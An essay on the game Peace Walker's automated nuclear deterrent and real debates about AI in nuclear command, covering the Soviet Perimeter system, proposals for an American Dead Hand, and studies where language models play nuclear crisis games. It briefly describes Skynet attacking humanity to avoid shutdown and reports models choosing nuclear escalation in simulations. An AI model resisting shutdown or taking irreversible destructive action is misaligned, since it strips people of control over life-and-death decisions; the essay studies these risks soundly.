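MSF returns to the lake to recover Peace Walker's nuclear missile because it could contaminate the water and terrorists might find it. Miller then suggests mounting the missile on ZEKE, the walking weapon that MSF has been building from captured parts. Snake is taken aback, but agrees. Strangelove, now out of work, helps develop ZEKE's AI. She tells Snake that she objects to nations' dependence on deterrence more than to deterrence itself, and promises not to make another Mammal Pod.

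The new danger comes from Paz, an undercover Cipher agent who has secretly fitted ZEKE with a cockpit. According to Metal Gear Wiki, this includes a pilot's seat inside the AI pod and levers for working the legs. Her ally Zadornov keeps escaping from his cell to distract everyone. When Paz takes control of ZEKE, she offers to let Snake keep it and his army if they will serve as Cipher's deterrent. He refuses, so she threatens to fire the missile at the East Coast of the United States and blame MSF.

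This suggests that her earlier failure to shoot Coldman, which had seemed to support his belief that people hesitate to kill, may have been part of her cover. Snake has to destroy ZEKE, the weapon he built for protection, and the fight is harder the more the player has developed it. Having a human pilot does not solve any of the problems of authority that Coldman's briefcase exposed.

Kojima explained the purpose of this part of the game in *Hideo Kojima Talks About Metal Gear Solid V's Humor, Violence and Finality* (Peckham, 2014). He said that the player builds an army to protect a country that has none, and the army grows until other powers want to destroy it. The player can then acquire the kind of weapon that the game has so far presented as completely wrong, and whether that is good or bad "is completely up to them". The player doesn't control the decision itself, since Snake agrees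 to arm ZEKE whatever the player thinks. But after the player has spent hours building MSF into a target, Miller's suggestion can seem reasonable.

*Metal Gear Solid V* (2015) gave players more control by letting them build and dismantle nuclear weapons online. According to Tech Square ATL's *How Metal Gear Solid V’s Design Betrays Its Anti-Nuclear Ideals*, researchers Ryan Scheiding and Dan Staines argue that the game's trophies undercut its anti-nuclear message because many players built a weapon only to dismantle it and collect the reward.

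## Real nuclear command and what the game adds to the debate about AI in it

Researchers who write about nuclear weapons in the Metal Gear series have mostly chosen the later *Metal Gear Solid V*. In *Metal Gear Solid V and Nuclear Disarmament*, a University of St Andrews blog post, yw47 (2018) discussed the game's online disarmament as a kind of virtual protest. In *The Pacifism of Metal Gear Solid*, Rebillard (2024) found that scholars agree the series opposes war but differ over how it does so. Sawada (2026) used *Metal Gear Solid 4* as the example in a Japanese column on what autonomous weapons do to soldiers' minds. Writers on AI and nuclear strategy seem not to have used *Peace Walker*.

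This may be because fans tend to describe the game as a story about grief. In *Metal Gear Solid*, a review of the new edition, Rezaee (2026) calls the Mammal Pod the ghost of Snake's mentor. Policy writers have also had more famous fiction to draw on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) open *Out of the Loop* with Kubrick's doomsday machine, Skynet from *The Terminator* and the WOPR computer from *WarGames*. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) traces the idea back to the 1957 film *The Invisible Boy*.

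*WarGames* (1983) is a much closer parallel to Peace Walker than Skynet, which attacks humanity to stop people from shutting it down. The film begins with an officer who refuses to turn his launch key in what proves to be a drill. The Pentagon responds by giving the job to a computer, for almost exactly the same reason Coldman does. A teenager then starts a simulation by accident, and NORAD's officers mistake it for a Soviet attack.

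That film had some real influence. Ronald Reagan saw it in June 1983 and asked the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs whether anyone could break into military computers like that. The general reported back that the problem was much worse than the president thought, and Reagan signed a directive on computer security the next year. Fred Kaplan tells the story in the first chapter of *Dark Territory* (2016), which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and the Climb to Modernize NC3* (2026) cites in its opening footnote. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.)

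### Perimeter

The real system most like Peace Walker went on duty in the Soviet Union in 1985, eleven years after the story is set. Its name was Perimeter, though Western writers often call it Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as semiautonomous. Once somebody had turned it on, it worked like this:

1. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
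2. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
3. If the link was dead, it treated the leaders as dead too, and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

According to *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, officers in the bunker would then have fired special command rockets, which would have flown across the country and radioed the launch order to any remaining missiles. Soviet designers considered a version without the officers but never built it. Most of this comes from retired insiders, and outsiders know much less about the system's present form.

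Perimeter is fail-deadly, like Peace Walker, but it requires far better evidence before it acts. False missile tracks would not set it off. An earthquake might register on the seismic sensors, and a reactor accident might raise the radiation readings, but neither would be likely to produce the whole pattern of a nuclear attack and also cut communication with Moscow. The officers may be a weaker safeguard than they seem, because they would be isolated underground with little information beyond the system's own readings, but they could still wait or refuse. Nobody knows what they would have done, which by Coldman's standard makes Perimeter a defective deterrent.

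Perimeter also had the defect of the machine in Kubrick's film, since the Soviet government never announced it. The secrecy is odd, because Nikita Khrushchev had boasted in the late 1950s that Soviet rockets would fire automatically, when no such system existed. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, explained the secrecy to the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 by saying that its makers wanted partly to calm their own leaders. A general secretary who saw a doubtful warning could wait, knowing that somebody would retaliate if it was true and he died. If Yarynich is right, some automation can make a false warning less dangerous, so long as the machine doesn't act on the warning itself.

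### The case for more automation

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States needs a Dead Hand of its own. They worried that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles might leave a president too few minutes to recognise an attack, choose a response and get the order out. They suggested an AI system that would detect the attack and direct American forces according to decisions made in advance.

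Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea a month later. He said he was as keen on military AI as anyone in the department, but that nuclear command was the one area where he paused.

A system that has to respond within minutes is riskier because it must rely on warning data, so it loses the protection Perimeter gets from waiting for explosions. American submarines make such speed unnecessary, and Britain has a low-tech plan in case nobody is left to give submarines orders. Each prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if the government has been destroyed. The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* lists these letters beside Dead Hand among the reasons no attacker can count on escaping retaliation by killing a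 country's leaders.

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes the argument that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) similarly argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that governments have more reason to automate if they doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If so, the states most likely to want such a machine are also the most likely to be nervous in a crisis.

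In *Artificial Intelligence* (Wavell Room, 2022), James McEvoy, a major in the British Army's signals corps, came nearer to Coldman's position. He argues that nuclear weapons did not prevent the confrontations over Berlin, Vietnam and Afghanistan because each side gambled that the other would back down. An AI that needed no human approval to launch would not back down, he thinks, so an enemy who knew this would stop bluffing and keep well away from anything that might provoke it. McEvoy also discusses B-59, the same submarine as Coldman, but more candidly. He accepts that a computer on board would probably have fired if its conditions were met, and that nobody would be there to refuse as Arkhipov did.

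McEvoy imagines an opponent who knows the AI will strike once triggered but not exactly what would trigger it. This weakens his argument, because such an opponent could trigger a strike by accident, and nobody on the other side could decide to hold back. He also emphasizes speed, since an AI can observe and decide much faster than a headquarters can. Speed is an advantage in battle but much less useful for retaliating against fixed targets that planners chose years ago.

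Researchers can at least partly test whether people find a machine's threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. Some respondents read a vague threat, and others read an explicit nuclear threat that would be carried out by either humans or an automated system. Respondents found both explicit threats more credible than the vague one. All three studies gave some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or more effective, but the evidence was inconsistent.

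So Coldman may be slightly right about credibility. But the respondents had simply read that the system existed, whereas a real state would have the difficult job of convincing its enemy. The imaginary Russia was also using its threat to protect a conquest. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country is already much easier to believe, so a machine can add less credibility to it. Members of the public thought the automated threat was more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use, but the MPs did not. That is slightly worrying, because MPs are closer to the decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch incredibly dangerous and do not recommend it.

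### What governments have promised

Nuclear command and control covers the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Governments' promises about AI mostly concern the order to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Singer notes that section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some such commitment by August 2026.

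The other two are Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A North Korean law of 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command. The law leaves open whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike.

These promises are hard to check. Coldman's test could not prove to Moscow that no human had ordered the launch, and a government today would have much the same difficulty proving that a human will always give that order. The wording is also loose enough that Perimeter would arguably satisfy it, because a person in a bunker makes the final decision. So would the game's Washington, where human officials agree to retaliate against an attack that isn't happening.

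The usual distinction between AI that decides and AI that only warns or advises is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review partly recognised this by promising a human in the loop for actions critical to informing a president's decision as well as carrying it out. The United States also checks radar and satellite warnings against each other. If an AI combined the two into a single estimate that an attack was 97% likely, officers who saw only that number could no longer check one against the other, even if every sensor worked perfectly. Asking another AI might not help much if both had learned from the same data.

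AI could still have a place in early warning. A good system might detect a physically impossible missile track or a faulty component, and so give people more time. But the officers would still need a way to look at the separate sensor readings, as they did in 1979.

### Language models in simulated crises

Payne's experiment at King's College London has attracted more attention than any other recent work on this subject. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All three are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

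Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. An accident rule sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and a model chose it deliberately only once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit.

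Some of these results bear on Coldman's theory. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly credible, yet nuclear weapons had been used by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. Across the tournament, opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Credible threats did not produce caution here. A player who expects the other side to escalate may have a reason to escalate first.

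The 95% figure needs careful interpretation, however, because Payne's rules often made escalation a good strategy. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a player who gained enough territory won. Models played both sides of every game, so the results do not show that human players would have been more restrained under the same rules. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence, and that the effect of deadlines cannot be fully separated from that of the scenarios containing them. None of the games tested whether a model could recognise a false warning, the most important problem in *Peace Walker*.

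Jensen and colleagues used a different method and got much lower numbers. They gave eight models 151 crisis and arms-control scenarios, in many variations, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

Part of the difference comes from the number of choices in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98^31). The scoring rules and pressure from an opponent could plausibly account for much of the rest.

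Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the answer choices. All five responses matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Coldman wanted a machine because he thought it would not waver, but on this evidence a language model would be poorly suited to the role.

Leo Keay ran hundreds of simulations of possible wars involving the United States and China, and he thinks Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he reports that nuclear use in his own simulations was usually limited and tended to come when one side was about to lose a regional war. He would use such models to explore what might happen in a crisis and leave the decisions to people.

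### Singer's objection

Peter W. Singer, a writer on the future of war, thinks the subject of AI launching nuclear weapons gets too much attention. He argues that no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life, and that authoritarian rulers are even less likely to do so than elected ones. He also sees no military need for it, because armed forces mostly want AI to find and hit moving targets, while nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually picked beforehand. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

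This argument is persuasive about starting a war but weaker about retaliation, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the article. A leader who arranges for something to happen after their death gives up very little power. The Soviet leadership, which did not like to share authority, built Perimeter, though even they kept an officer in it.

Singer is more worried about how AI could lead humans into a nuclear war through arms races, misperception and weapons that leave less time to think. The last two are close to what happens in the game's version of Washington, where officials nearly start a war because they trust their screens and think they have only ten minutes. People who know only that *Peace Walker* is about an AI with a nuclear missile might still take it for another of the stories Singer complains about.

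### Where the story fits and where it doesn't

The deception is the most realistic part of the plot. Singer points out that an AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to withstand enemies who tamper with its inputs, which engineers have found very hard to achieve. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's interview suggests that a cyberattack may be the most plausible way to disable a nuclear response, because a deep bunker protects the people inside but not the networks connecting them to the weapons. Coldman's task is easier than any foreign hacker's would be, because he owns the machine and has secret access to NORAD. Real systems have insiders too, though one person would probably find it much harder to falsify several independent sensors at once.

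The time pressure is also believable. Singer says leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and consider a response, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to under 10 minutes. He adds that people in a hurry tend to fix on the first idea anyone suggests. Lowther and McGiffin share nearly the same worry but conclude that a machine should help give the order, while Singer wants limits on the weapons that shorten the time.

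The game is much less reliable about who can order a launch. In reality, an officer with a pistol could not start a nuclear war by claiming the authority, because a launch order must carry codes that identify the president or a lawful successor. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs has no power to order a strike. But Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to military officers in various circumstances. The real American system also concentrates power in one person, since a president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and eventually discharged him.

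Nothing in a real arsenal resembles the Mammal Pod's copy of The Boss. Developers do try to give language models something like values, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Payne suspects that this training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, though he cannot prove it from outside the company. If he is right, the restraint weakened under time pressure but did not disappear. In the two games where GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen something less extreme, and the accident rule escalated that choice to all-out war.
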